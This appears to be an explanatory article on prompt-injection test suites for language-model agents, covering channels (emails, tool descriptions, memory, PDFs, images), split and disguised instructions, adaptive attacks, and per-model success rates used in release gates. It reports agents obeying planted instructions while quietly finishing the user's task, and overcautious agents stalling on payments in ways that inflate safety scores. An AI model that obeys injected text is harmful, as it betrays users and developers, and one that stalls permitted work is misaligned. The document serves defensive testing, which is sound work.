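# Test suites for prompt injection and their use as release gates

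## What is prompt injection, and what does a test case for it contain?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places text in the model's input to get the model to follow it against the wishes of the user or the developer. In August 2026 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that ranks software risks, again put prompt injection first on its list for language-model applications (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). That rank reflects practitioners' judgement, and prompt injection would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. According to OWASP, teams work hard enough to prevent it that few clean exploits reach a public database. Developers can learn little from so few incidents about how exposed a particular product is, so most of what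 they know comes from tests.

### Why a model can be injected

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. A database that receives a properly parameterised query treats whatever a visitor typed as a value, never as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a language model, which only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the web page the system has just opened reach the model as one stream of text. Developers can train a model to give priority to instructions from trusted sources, or mark which passages are data. David C regards both as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that lacks one, and doubts that anyone will ever eliminate the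 vulnerability completely.

The problem grows when the model can act. An agent is a model that runs in a loop. It reads its context, calls a tool (for example, to search a mailbox or send a payment), receives the tool's output and chooses the next call. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, points out that trusted prompts and untrusted tool outputs share the same context memory, with only textual separators between them. The host, which some writers call the harness or scaffold, is the software that runs the loop. It supplies the tools, assembles the model's input, asks the user for permission and runs any filters.

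Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's inbox. One of the messages, from a stranger, contains a line asking the assistant to send the user's calendar to an outside address. The attack fails if the assistant writes its summary and sends nothing, and succeeds if it sends the calendar, even though the user never saw the line and the stranger never had access to the assistant. CyberScoop describes a similar hypothetical case, in which a user asks an agent for an out-of-office reply and the agent, after reading a planted email, sends a resignation message instead.

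Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives in outside content that the system reads during a task. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who tries to get a shop's chatbot to ignore the shop's instructions. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) defines prompt injection as an attack by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI, which excludes the direct kind, while OWASP's definition includes both. Anyone comparing two published scores for "prompt injection" has to check which definition each is based on.

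Jailbreaking is a different attack that often uses similar wording. A jailbreak targets the model's safety training to obtain content that the model would normally refuse to produce. Prompt injection overrides someone's trusted instructions, whatever the attacker's goal. The survey *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) gives the example of text that makes a support bot recommend a competitor, which breaks the application's rules but no safety rule. A forbidden request to a model with no developer instructions is a jailbreak but not an injection. Test collections mix the two. Of the 24 attack templates that Damianakis and Psounis took from the suite Agent-SafetyBench, 20 were jailbreaks, so a high pass rate on those templates would be weak evidence that a model resists instructions planted in emails.

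### The parts of a test case

A test case turns the inbox story into something a program can run and score.

| Part | What it fixes | In the inbox example |
|---|---|---|
| User's task | The legitimate request | Summarise the morning's email |
| Attacker's goal | The outcome the attacker seeks | The calendar reaches an outside address |
| Channel | The route by which untrusted content reaches the model | The body of an incoming email |
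| Form of the instruction | Whole, split or disguised | One complete sentence in plain English |
| Success check | The evidence that counts as success | A sent message to that address with the calendar in it |
| Clean run | The same task without the attack | The same inbox without the planted line |

A split instruction is divided into parts that appear in separate places, and no single part states it in full. A disguised instruction is encoded, reworded or hidden in a way that may cause a reader or a filter to miss it.

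*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a suite along these lines that much later work reuses. Its simulated offices, banks and travel agencies contain placeholders where an outsider's text would naturally appear. After each run, two functions written in ordinary code inspect the state of the environment. One checks whether the agent completed the user's task, and the other checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a judge, meaning a language model that decides the outcome from a record of the run, because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

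The attacker's goal also has to be achievable, or the agent's failure to carry it out doesn't show resistance. For *InjecAgent*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) had a model draft the attacker instructions and found that about 30% lacked a detail the tool required, such as the currency for a sale. An agent given one of these would have stopped to ask for the missing detail, which would have looked like resistance. The researchers corrected the instructions by hand. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how AgentDojo checks for the same problem. It also gives the agent the attacker's goals alone, as if the user had requested them, to measure how often the agent can achieve them.

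Testers compute two measures from a set of such cases. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack runs, or of scenarios, in which the attacker's goal is reached; the two shares are the same when each scenario is run once. Utility is the share of the user's legitimate tasks that the system completes, measured both on clean runs and with attacks present. An assistant may complete the user's task and also carry out the attack, for example by writing a perfect summary and also sending off the calendar. Debenedetti and colleagues define utility under attack so that such a run fails, because it had an adversarial side effect. *SecOPD* (2026), a later study on the same suite, describes utility under attack as success at the user's task under injection, and notes that a run can count towards both utility and ASR.

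The clean run is meant to catch a system that looks safe because it does very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo tasks under the default system prompt. According to the records, the agent had often postponed financial actions when the request left details unspecified. The experimenters switched to a prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act, so that inaction would no longer be mistaken for resistance. The system prompt is part of the host, so a change in the host can alter the score even when the model stays the same.

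This matters most for a release gate, which is a rule that blocks a new version of a model or host from shipping unless it passes stated tests. If the gate checks only ASR, a version that has become too cautious to carry out a user's request to pay a bill will pass. Requiring a minimum utility score as well would block that version.

### The first suites, 2023 to 2024

BIPIA, the earliest of the three well-known suites, tests models that only write answers. In *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023) covered five applications: answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarising articles. They wrote 250 attacker instructions and inserted them one at a time, each in full, at the beginning, middle or end of the outside content. All 25 models tested were vulnerable to some degree.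 The average ASR was about 12%, and GPT-4's was 31%. Instructions at the end of the content worked best.

InjecAgent, by Zhan and colleagues, moved the test to agents with tools. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Each case puts one complete attacker instruction in a single field of a tool response, such as the text of a product review. The test starts when the response comes back and records which tool the agent calls next. GPT-4, prompted to act as an agent, followed the attacker in 24% of valid runs, and in 47% when a fixed, emphatic sentence preceded the instruction. Counting only valid runs matters for weaker models, because many of their outputs were too garbled to classify.

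In AgentDojo, the agent worked through the whole task, which could take up to 18 tool calls. The first version paired 97 user tasks with attacker goals from the same environment to make 629 cases. Its main attack was a single stock message placed in data that the agent would read. This attack succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% once a separate detector screened the data. Even without an attack, every model completed less than 66% of the user tasks. This limited ability also lowered the attack success rate, because a weak agent may accept the planted instruction and then fail to carry it out. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to attack, and Yi and colleagues saw the same tendency on text tasks.

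Debenedetti and colleagues offered AgentDojo as a framework for new attacks, not as a fixed suite whose cases stay the same whatever system is under test. Many evaluations nevertheless run the stock message and report the result. The set of cases has also grown. *SecOPD* lists 949 pairs for version 1.2.1, and all the growth is in the office environment, which went from 240 pairs to 560. Office tasks therefore count for much more of an overall ASR from the newer version than of one from 2024.

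Some current models resist the stock attack with no added defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports an attack success rate below 10% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Developers have had time to train models to rank instructions by their source, and the attack's wording has been public since 2024, so a low rate could reflect a general habit of ignoring planted instructions or familiarity with this one. Not all models resist such attacks. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, measured a success rate of 54.9% against GPT-4.1, an older model, with a fixed instruction in a tool's output.

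### How a narrow suite can mislead

A low ASR for complete instructions in one place may not hold for incomplete instructions or other placements. Sakib and colleagues moved identical text from a tool's output to its description, which the model reads before choosing a tool, and the ASR for Gemini-3-Flash rose from 8.8% to 74.6%. Across the 13 models tested, testing outputs alone understated the worse of the two results by a median of only 1.4 percentage points. But a team that has tested only one placement cannot tell from its score whether its model is typical or closer to Gemini-3-Flash.

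Test suites also omit many forms that an injected instruction can take. Damianakis and Psounis sorted attack templates into six classes according to how the text works on the model, and found that the suites behind many defence evaluations use only two to four of them. Their obfuscation class, which includes most disguised instructions as well as split ones, accounts for about 5% of templates from thirteen benchmarks, but 69% of a sample from *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant protected by working defences. The sample shows what attackers try against defences, but it is weaker evidence of what works, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions in the competition data reached their goal. Among thirteen publicly disclosed incidents that Damianakis and Psounis examined, only one relied on obfuscation, or two counting documented variants,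 and plain text that arrived by an unguarded route was usually enough.

Defences can look better than they are for the same reason. In *AutoDojo*, a filter cut the stock attack's success rate against DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but adaptive attacks, which change in response to the system's behaviour, still succeeded in 8.2% of cases. The filter also lowered clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

### What a broader suite varies

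The first two things to vary in a test case are the channel and the form of the planted text, and early suites lag behind published attacks on form. In 27 of the 37 attack papers surveyed by Wang and colleagues, the planted text was in some way invisible: encoded, hidden in an image, buried in a long context or worded so as not to look like an instruction. All five benchmarks they compared, including BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, relied on templates written in advance.

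The attacker's goal is a third dimension. In 30 of the 37 papers the attacker wants the system to do the wrong thing, in four to leak data and in two to stall. None of the 41 defences in the survey protects against stalling. The choice of goals also affects the score. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the request was obviously sensitive, such as emailing out a security code, so a suite with many such requests will make the system under test look more secure than it is.

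A test case also contains the user's task. Wang and colleagues argue that existing suites overlook context-dependent tasks, in which the user authorises the agent to act on what it finds. The agent may have to copy an account number from a document, choose its next step based on a report, pick the cheapest of several offers, or follow the instructions in a named file. It can't protect itself by ignoring outside text, because it needs that text to do the task. By their count, 34 of the 41 defences cannot support such tasks. Their criticism of existing suites is slightly overstated, since AgentDojo already includes a request to pay a bill whose details are in a file. But AgentDojo lacks an attack designed to exploit that dependence, such as a false account number in a payment the user requested.

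Their own benchmark, AgentPI, supplies attacks of this kind. Defences that check whether an action is permitted brought calls to unauthorised tools close to zero, but did little about altered values, false branches and corrupted calculations. One of the strictest reduced utility to below 0.3. Wang and colleagues tested only GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. *AgentDyn* (2026) also found that defences struggled, including nearly all of those with near-perfect results on earlier suites. Its suite has more complex, changing tasks in which some outside instructions are helpful.

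Attacks also tend to succeed more often when the user's request leaves more of the action open. *AutoDojo* sorted requests in AgentDojo's banking tasks into three groups by how fully they specified the action. Its attacks on an undefended Gemini-2.5-Flash succeeded in 66.7% of cases in the least specified group, 23.2% in the middle group and 13.9% in the fully specified group. The groups are small, but the order was broadly the same in the other environments.

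An attack can span more than one session. An agent with long-term memory may read a planted document today and act on it weeks later, in a conversation about something else. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that tests attacks that build up across sessions. Chu classified the papers alone, and the search left out most industry reports, so companies may well run such tests privately.

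## How much does the channel of the attack change the result?

An attack can always fail through one channel and always work through another. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Haochuan Kevin Wang, 2026) tested five models in March 2026 with plainly worded instructions placed in several channels. DeepSeek Chat never obeyed an instruction stored in its memory (24 runs) but always obeyed one in a tool result (8 runs). A team that tested only one of these channels would have judged the model either safe or defenceless, depending on which it chose.

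### The channels that suites cover

Channels differ in who can write to them and how much the user trusts them. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares six publicly documented attacks. In one, the attacker put text in a public GitHub issue (a bug report that anyone can file), and the user asked the agent to look into it. In another, the attacker's text was in a skill (a package of instructions that extends what an agent can do) that the user had accepted as trustworthy. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, also lists configurations and software dependencies as channels for malicious content.

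Published suites and studies cover at least these channels:

- Web pages, emails and documents, which the early suites BIPIA and AgentDojo already included.
- File names, file contents, configuration files, archives and terminal output (the text that programs print as they run). Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, plant text in all five.
- Tickets, monitoring alerts, logs, written procedures and team chat. Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, use these to test agents that help to run computer networks.
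- Tool descriptions, where Sakib and colleagues found Gemini-3-Flash far easier to attack than through tool outputs.
- Memory, meaning the notes an agent keeps for later use. *MemForm* (2026) is a suite devoted to it.
- PDFs, images and audio. Wang's study includes PDFs and audio transcripts, and *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026) deals with documents that reach the model as images.

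### How a suite records the channel

Developers can fix a failure more easily if the record of the run shows how the attacker's text got in. Each attack scenario in INFUSE lists where its text may go, using the five categories above. During the run, the host also labels everything the agent reads as one of twelve types, such as a configuration file, log, error message or program output.

The suite needs both labels because the same planted text can reach the agent in more than one way. The agent may read a line from a configuration file by opening the file, or it may see the line in an error message when a program fails. A filter on opened files would catch the line only in the first case.

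NetInjectBench labels every scenario with the type of record that carries the attack, the harm the attacker seeks, and the pretext, such as a false approval or a made-up emergency. A tester can use these labels to check whether failures cluster around a channel or a kind of request.

That check works only if the suite tries each kind of request on several channels. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes a way to do this. Every attack combines one goal with one channel, and a scheduler prioritizes the combinations it has used least. It skips combinations that make no sense for a given task.

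### One model, several results

Wang had every agent summarise some material and email a report to a supervisor. In most scenarios the attacker wanted the agent to send another report to an outside address. The table gives successful attacks out of total runs, with no defence in place.

| Where the instruction was | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek Chat | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
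|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In memory before the session began | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| In the result of a tool call | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| On a web page that one agent summarised for another | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| In a request that the agent first raise its own privileges | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

The attacker's request in the last row is different from those in the other rows. Wang attributes the low numbers to how crude that request is and doesn't take them as a sign that the models would resist a better one.

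The difference between DeepSeek's results in the first two rows is too large to be chance. The usual 95% interval puts the true success rate at about 68% or higher for eight successes in eight runs, and at about 14% or lower for none in 24. Wang also repeated the memory test in three batches over 17 days. It is less clear how far the result extends beyond this set-up, because Wang tested only one kind of task and set the models' randomness to zero, so repeating a case adds little new information.

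Wang tentatively suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored memories less than live tool results. The third row fits this poorly, because the second agent read the instruction from shared memory and obeyed it all eight times. It may have trusted another agent's summary more than a bare record, or the surrounding text may have made the difference. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

### Agents that work in a terminal

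INFUSE has many more tasks, models and runs than Wang's study. Its 40 tasks include fixing bugs, organising files and setting up servers. The agent works in an isolated container and issues one operating-system command per turn. The 56 attack scenarios cover five kinds of harm: leaking data, altering data without permission, gaining extra privileges, weakening the system's safeguards and bringing in untrustworthy software.

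Nguyen and colleagues collected 26,220 attack runs without defenses from 19 models. They ran each scenario only on tasks with a suitable channel, and some models completed far fewer runs than others. The attack success rate, averaged over the models, was 19.6% according to a judge and 15.4% according to an automatic check for concrete traces, such as changed credentials or stolen files. Much of the gap arises because the judge also counts runs in which the agent began to follow the attacker but did not finish.

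The judge's scores ranged from 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 41.9% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite-Preview. Sonnet's score is misleading because a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn readers not to take it as evidence of robustness. The same model scored 11.4% on the automatic check. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano had the next lowest judge scores, both 8.4%.

Newer and more capable models were not always safer. GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 26.3%, against 8.4% for the much smaller GPT-5-Nano. The later GPT-5.4 had a rate of 12.6%, though the automatic check showed a smaller improvement over GPT-5, from 25.8% to 19.6%. Among Google's small models, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had a rate of 17.6%, less than half that of its successor.

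According to the run records, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate step that it had to complete before the user's task. It then did both, and finished the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A user who looked only at the finished work would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues break these rates down by model, task and kind of harm, but not by channel. They have released the run records, so others could calculate the ASR for each channel. The results by task hint that the ASR may vary widely between channels, since it was 4.6% for an image-processing task and 51.6% for a technical-writing task. The tasks expose different channels, but they also differ in difficulty and in which attacks fit them, so the spread could have several causes.

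The position of the text within a channel may also have raised the average. In 50 of the 56 scenarios, the instruction comes at the end of the content, where Yi and colleagues found that instructions worked best in BIPIA.

### Defences that cover one channel and miss another

Nguyen and colleagues compared defences on five models, using 20 attacks and up to ten tasks chosen because undefended agents did badly on them. The starting ASR of 58.2% is therefore much higher than in the full suite, and the reductions can't be generalised to the full suite.

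| Defence | What it does | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 58.2% |
| Instruction hardening | Reminds the agent after every step to follow only the user's request | 14.3% |
| Delimiters | Mark outside content as data and name its source | about 26% |
| Rewriting | Rephrases outside content as neutral facts | about 42% |
| Qwen Guard | Screens outside content with a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard | Screens outside content with a safety classifier | 44.0% |

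The last two are chat-safety classifiers, built to flag harmful messages in conversations. Here they had to find instructions inside files and program output, and more than 40% of the attacks still succeeded, possibly because many of the planted requests, such as a change to a version number, would not look harmful in a chat. A classifier that developers already run on conversations may therefore not protect their agent from instructions planted in the files it reads.

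Even the best of the five defences had uneven side effects. With hardening, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite's completion rate for user tasks under attack rose by 42.4 percentage points, while Gemma-3-12B's fell by 16.9 points. Rewriting made two of the five models slightly easier to attack. Task coverage also varied between models and defences, so small differences in the table mean little.

In a separate comparison, Meta-SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama models trained to resist injection, cut the ASR from 25.8% to 11.5% for the smaller model and from 29.6% to 7.8% for the larger one. Two systems that check permissions before each action did not measurably reduce it, but in the AgentPI results such checks almost eliminated calls to unauthorised tools. INFUSE agents do everything through one general-purpose command line, so rules about which tools an agent may use restrict it less. Nguyen and colleagues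 also had to adapt both systems to that setting, and they limit their conclusion to the adapted versions.

Wang found a clearer mismatch between defence and channel. Wang tested a filter on what agents write to memory, a detector for suspicious outgoing requests, markers around tool results, and all three together. On GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, none of the four options stopped any attack through tool results or through the web page that one agent summarised for another. Each defence covered one point in the system, and the attacker's text could enter or act somewhere else, so the attacker did not need to know about the defence or adapt to it.

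These results come from eight runs per combination and simple imitations of the defences, so they are weak evidence about any commercial product. They are also not entirely consistent. The memory filter stopped all 12 attacks that arrived in PDFs but not all of those from web pages, although both kinds had to pass through a memory write. Wang doesn't explain the difference.

### Memory

Memory is harder to test than a web page because the harm may come much later than the attack. *MemForm* tests five points at which an attacker could interfere as an agent turns what it reads into stored memories. Attacks succeeded at a noticeable rate at all five. The experimenters then rebuilt the agent with a second software framework and saw broadly the same pattern, so a bug in the first framework is an unlikely cause. However, both versions used the same memory design, and other designs might do better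 or worse.

The type of content the agent reads also matters. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) reports that plain text was more likely than images or PDFs to leave a lasting malicious entry in the agent's memory, though all three could do so.

A test suite for memory attacks has to inspect what the agent stored as well as what it did, because a test that checks only the final action can miss a poisoned memory. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (2026) reports an example from jailbreaking, a neighbouring field. One defence reduced the final attack success rate to 0%, but under an attack on memory, 95.65% of the stored entries were still unsafe. The defence blocked the harmful answer at the last step but left the entries in memory, where a later session or a different agent could read them.

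Wang's study suggests that a model may behave differently when writing a memory than when reading one. A marker in each planted instruction showed how far it spread. In 40 runs, Claude models that summarised a poisoned web page never copied the instruction into shared memory. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory and Claude Haiku 4.5 read it, Haiku carried out the attack in two runs out of three. Three runs are too few to establish a rate (the 95% interval is 21% to 94%), and Wang presents the result as a hypothesis, but it is a reason to test separately how models respond to memories they read.

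### PDFs, images and sound

A PDF can contain text that is invisible on the page but that a program still extracts. Wang tested visible and invisible instructions in PDFs, with three runs for each combination. DeepSeek obeyed both kinds every time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 obeyed neither. GPT-4o-mini obeyed the invisible instruction once and never obeyed the visible one. Wang describes this as a higher success rate for invisible text, but the difference is a single run. The DeepSeek result shows that invisible text can work, so a person can't rule out an attack by checking the displayed page.

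GPT-5-mini also had an ASR of zero on PDFs, but only because it never opened the files. It completed none of the user's tasks either, and Wang excluded it from the analysis. A suite that reported only ASR by channel would have listed it as fully resistant, alongside Claude Haiku.

The host can determine whether a channel exists. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) describes what investigators, their software and a language model can each see in a piece of digital evidence. Text in a photograph's metadata, for instance, reaches the model if the host extracts the metadata as text, but not if it passes on only the picture. A host update that adds metadata to the model's input would open a new channel without any change to the model. A release gate's list of channels therefore needs review whenever the host changes.

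When an attack is in an image, a model may fail to follow the planted instruction because it couldn't read it. *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* separates failures to read from failures to follow by asking a model, in different runs, to copy out the planted passage, to identify what it requests, and to do the original task. For a Qwen model, reading was often not the obstacle. Even when it could copy out the passage correctly, it followed none of the instructions to add something to its answer and only 3.7% of those to change the answer's format. It did follow most of the instructions to replace its answer.

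That result limits what developers can expect from converting text to images, which *Render Before Reading* proposes as a defence, because it may protect against one kind of instruction and not another. A model can also score low on the reading test because it follows the instructions instead of copying them, so a low score doesn't prove that it failed to read them. When the experimenters supplied the replacement instructions as text and asked the model to copy them out, it obeyed them in 89 of 90 cases.

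*Multimodal-SEA* (2026) tests more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, against an attacker who converses with the agent and sends it misleading images and other media. This is social engineering, which is broader than prompt injection because the attacker may offer false evidence without giving any instructions. Attacks succeeded against all seven models, and the agents missed between 21.6% and 70.9% of the deceptive material in the English tasks, depending on the model. Adding explicit safety rules to the system prompt, tested on two of the models, did not remove the problem.

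The evidence on sound is thinner. Wang reports that spoken instructions had no effect, because the models treated them as narration. But the test used audio transcripts, so it reveals little about models that process sound directly.

### What an average can hide

DeepSeek's ASR over all four of Wang's scenarios was 25% (17 successes in 68 runs), but the rates in the individual scenarios were 0%, 100%, 100% and about 4%. The overall rate depends on how many runs Wang devoted to each scenario. Weighting the scenarios equally would have given an average of 51% from the same results. A release gate with a limit of 30% would have passed the model on the first calculation and blocked it on the second.

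An attacker who finds that a model ignores instructions injected in emails but follows those in tool descriptions will use tool descriptions. If a suite weights ten channels equally, and a system resists every attack on nine of them but always fails on the tenth, the average ASR is only 10%, even though anyone who can write to the tenth channel will always succeed.

NetInjectBench has 130 scenarios: 80 attacks, 40 ordinary tasks and 10 in which the agent should make a major change that the operator has properly approved. Shayoni and colleagues tested three small open models, for a total of 240 attack runs. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of these runs. A simple rule that blocked all configuration changes reduced this to 5%.

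The remaining 5% were the 12 runs in which the attacker wanted information about the network's layout. The rule didn't cover that request, so it failed every time. It also blocked every approved change. If the suite had contained more attacks aimed at information, the rule would have scored much worse.

Shayoni and colleagues sorted results by channel and found that team chat stood out as a weak point, both for this rule and for a prompt that told the agent to distrust outside text. They link the rule's weakness to requests for the network's layout. Chat itself may therefore be a dangerous channel, or it may have carried the requests that the defence missed. Trying the same requests in tickets and logs would show which explanation is right.

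The defence that did best checked each major change against a separate approval record. It allowed no unsafe action in 240 attack runs and let all the approved changes through. This result follows largely from the design, since no attack came with a genuine approval, and it holds only if the attacker can't alter the record. The check applies to the action regardless of where the request came from, so it doesn't need a separate version for each channel.

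Some developers publish separate figures for different settings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) gives an ASR of 0% in a constrained coding environment, even with 200 attempts, and 17.8% on a single attempt when the model operated a graphical interface. The two settings differ in their tasks and tools as well as their channels, so the channel may not explain the whole gap. A customer who wants the model to operate a desktop still needs the graphical interface figure, which a combined score would hide.

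Reporting a separate figure for each channel requires more runs. Seeing no unsafe actions in 240 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. If those runs were spread evenly over the 12 types of record that NetInjectBench uses for its attacks and ordinary tasks, each type would get 20 runs, and seeing no unsafe actions in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%. A team that wants to set a strict limit for every channel has to plan enough runs on each one, or accept that finding no unsafe actions on a rarely tested channel is weak evidence.

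## What do tests with split instructions show?

The results for individual channels come mostly from attacks that deliver the whole instruction at once. An attacker who can write to two places, or twice to the same place, can also split the instruction into parts. Few suites test split instructions, and the published results for them differ greatly between models.

### Where the parts can lie

Published tests and demonstrations divide attacks in four ways:

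- Within one document. The survey *Agentic AI Security* (2025) gives the example of a recruitment tool that reads a CV with fragments of an instruction in different sections.
- Across separate items that the agent reads during one task, such as two tool results. *The Devil is in the Context* recounts a demonstration against the coding agent Devin in which two web pages each supplied part of the attacker's instructions.
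- Across turns. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, spread an attack over what the agent reads in up to five turns.
- Across sessions, with the agent's memory carrying the attacker's text from one to the next.

*The Devil is in the Context* counts payloads by the number of pieces the attacker supplies. A single web page that sets out a five-step plan is therefore one payload, however many steps the agent takes to carry it out.

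*Blocking at the Boundary* studies a related kind of attack that it calls staged. In a staged attack, at least two causally linked steps must each advance the attacker's goal, and cutting one instruction into pieces doesn't qualify. In one run, a false note in a tool's response led an agent to issue an extra refund of $3,612.59 three steps later. The planted text was in one place but the harm took several steps, so a suite needs to label separately whether the text is split and whether the attack is staged.

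### Why a check on single items can pass every part

Many filters examine one email, page or tool result at a time, but the model has everything it has read so far in one context and can connect sentences from different items. If the text is harmful only in combination, the filter never examines the harmful combination. Making the filter stricter may not help much, because the parts can resemble ordinary text and the filter would then also flag many harmless messages.

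Checks that examine one item at a time can still catch some split attacks. Jiang and colleagues ran a detector over the data that agents retrieved, and the success rate of injections spread over several turns fell from 79.9% to 12.7% for GPT-4o and from 93.1% to 6.9% for Qwen-3. Presumably enough of the parts still looked like instructions. The same detector did much less against poisoned memories, where the success rate for Qwen-3 fell from 48.0% to 41.2%. Testers therefore have to measure a filter separately on each kind of split.

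Another option is to check what the agent is about to do, using the record of everything that led up to it. *Blocking at the Boundary* tests an auditor of this kind on staged attacks against Claude Code and Codex. With Claude Sonnet 5 as its model, the auditor blocked 86% of the actions that advanced an attack and wrongly blocked 6% to 8% of the others. The strongest earlier auditor in the comparison caught less than half of the attack actions. The recorded runs contain about three consequential actions each, so the new auditor would interrupt roughly one legitimate run in five if its errors were independent.

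### Seven models, fixed and adapted cases

Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed figures in *Divide and Inject*. They tested seven models in email, GitHub and Slack environments. Each environment had three user tasks, and each task was paired with nine attacker goals, which involved leaking data, deleting data or damaging a reputation. This makes 81 task-goal pairs per model.

The table gives the share of pairs in which the attacker achieved their goal. "Adapted" means that a program revised the case based on the target's responses, with up to 129 runs per pair.

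| Model | Split, fixed | Whole, adapted | Split, parts together, adapted | Split, separate tool results, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.7% | 46.9% | 65.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 3.7% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 3.7% | 54.3% | 61.7% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 13.6% | 37.0% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
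| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 7.4% | 23.5% | 72.8% | 33.3% |
| Average | 5.1% | 32.8% | 61.4% | 40.7% |

A release gate that used only the fixed cases, with a limit of 10%, would have passed six of the seven models. Of the 29 successes with the fixed cases, 26 were in GitHub (11 of them against Gemma) and none were in Slack. A team building a Slack assistant would have seen a perfect score, yet the adapted cases with the parts together succeeded in 55.0% of Slack pairs.

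The models ranked differently when the parts were in separate tool results. Qwen went from 71.6% to 3.7%, while Ministral went from 61.7% to 85.2%. In a second version of this test, with more surrounding text, the average was 47.6%. Lee and colleagues warn that they changed other features of the planted text along with its location, so the separation may not have caused the differences. Still, a tester who tried only one arrangement would have badly misjudged Qwen.

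GPT-5.6-Luna was by far the most resistant model overall, but it was weaker in email. With the parts together, all seven of its failures were in email, where it failed on 25.9% of the pairs.

Attackers sometimes do better by leaving the instruction whole. Another automated method, which did not split the instruction, succeeded in 66.7% of pairs against GPT-4.1 and 84.0% against Ministral. Both rates were higher than those for split instructions whose parts were kept together. A suite that replaced its whole instructions with split ones would miss some of the worst results.

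### What the controls teach a test designer

A high score on split cases could have several causes, so Lee and colleagues ran controls to distinguish them. One set of controls used the four models on which splitting had made the most difference. They tested whole and split instructions, each with and without long surrounding text, and allowed the same maximum number of runs in all four conditions. With the surrounding text, split instructions succeeded in 75.3% of pairs and whole ones in 25.3%. Without it, split instructions succeeded in 0% and whole ones in 29.3%.

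A tester who wrote split cases as short, bare snippets might therefore conclude that a model resists them, when it would fail on documents of realistic length. The whole-instruction control shows that length alone doesn't explain the failures. Because of how the four models were chosen, the 50-point gap between split and whole instructions probably overstates the effect on a typical model.

In another control, the experimenters replaced one part of the split instruction in each successful attack with neutral text of the same length, then ran each altered case three times. Between 0% and 29.3% still succeeded, depending on the model, the environment and the part removed. None succeeded with both parts removed, so the rest of the planted text was not enough by itself.

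If an attack still succeeds with one part of its instruction removed, the remaining part contains enough of the instruction, so the case is a poor test of whether a model combines information. A suite should label such cases separately. It should also run the intact attack as often as the altered versions, because an attack chosen for succeeding once may fail on the next run even with every part present. Without those reruns, a chance failure of an altered version would make the missing part look more important than it is.

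### Why these rates are not rates per attempt

Lee and colleagues count a pair as lost if the attack succeeds in any of the runs. An attack that works in only 1% of independent attempts has about a 73% chance of working at least once in 129. The average of 61.4% therefore doesn't mean a planted text works six times in ten, and it can't be compared with the INFUSE average, which comes from single runs.

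The comparison between the adapted and fixed cases is complicated because the adapted cases were revised and also had many more chances to succeed. Running each fixed case 129 times unchanged would show how much the extra chances contributed. The comparison between whole and split instructions is fairer because both had the same maximum number of runs.

Counting a pair as lost after any success also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes, since one false alarm is enough. The judge here, GPT-4o, is an older model, but it recorded no successes in thousands of runs against GPT-5.6-Luna with the parts apart. This suggests that false alarms were rare, at least in tests of GPT-5.6-Luna.

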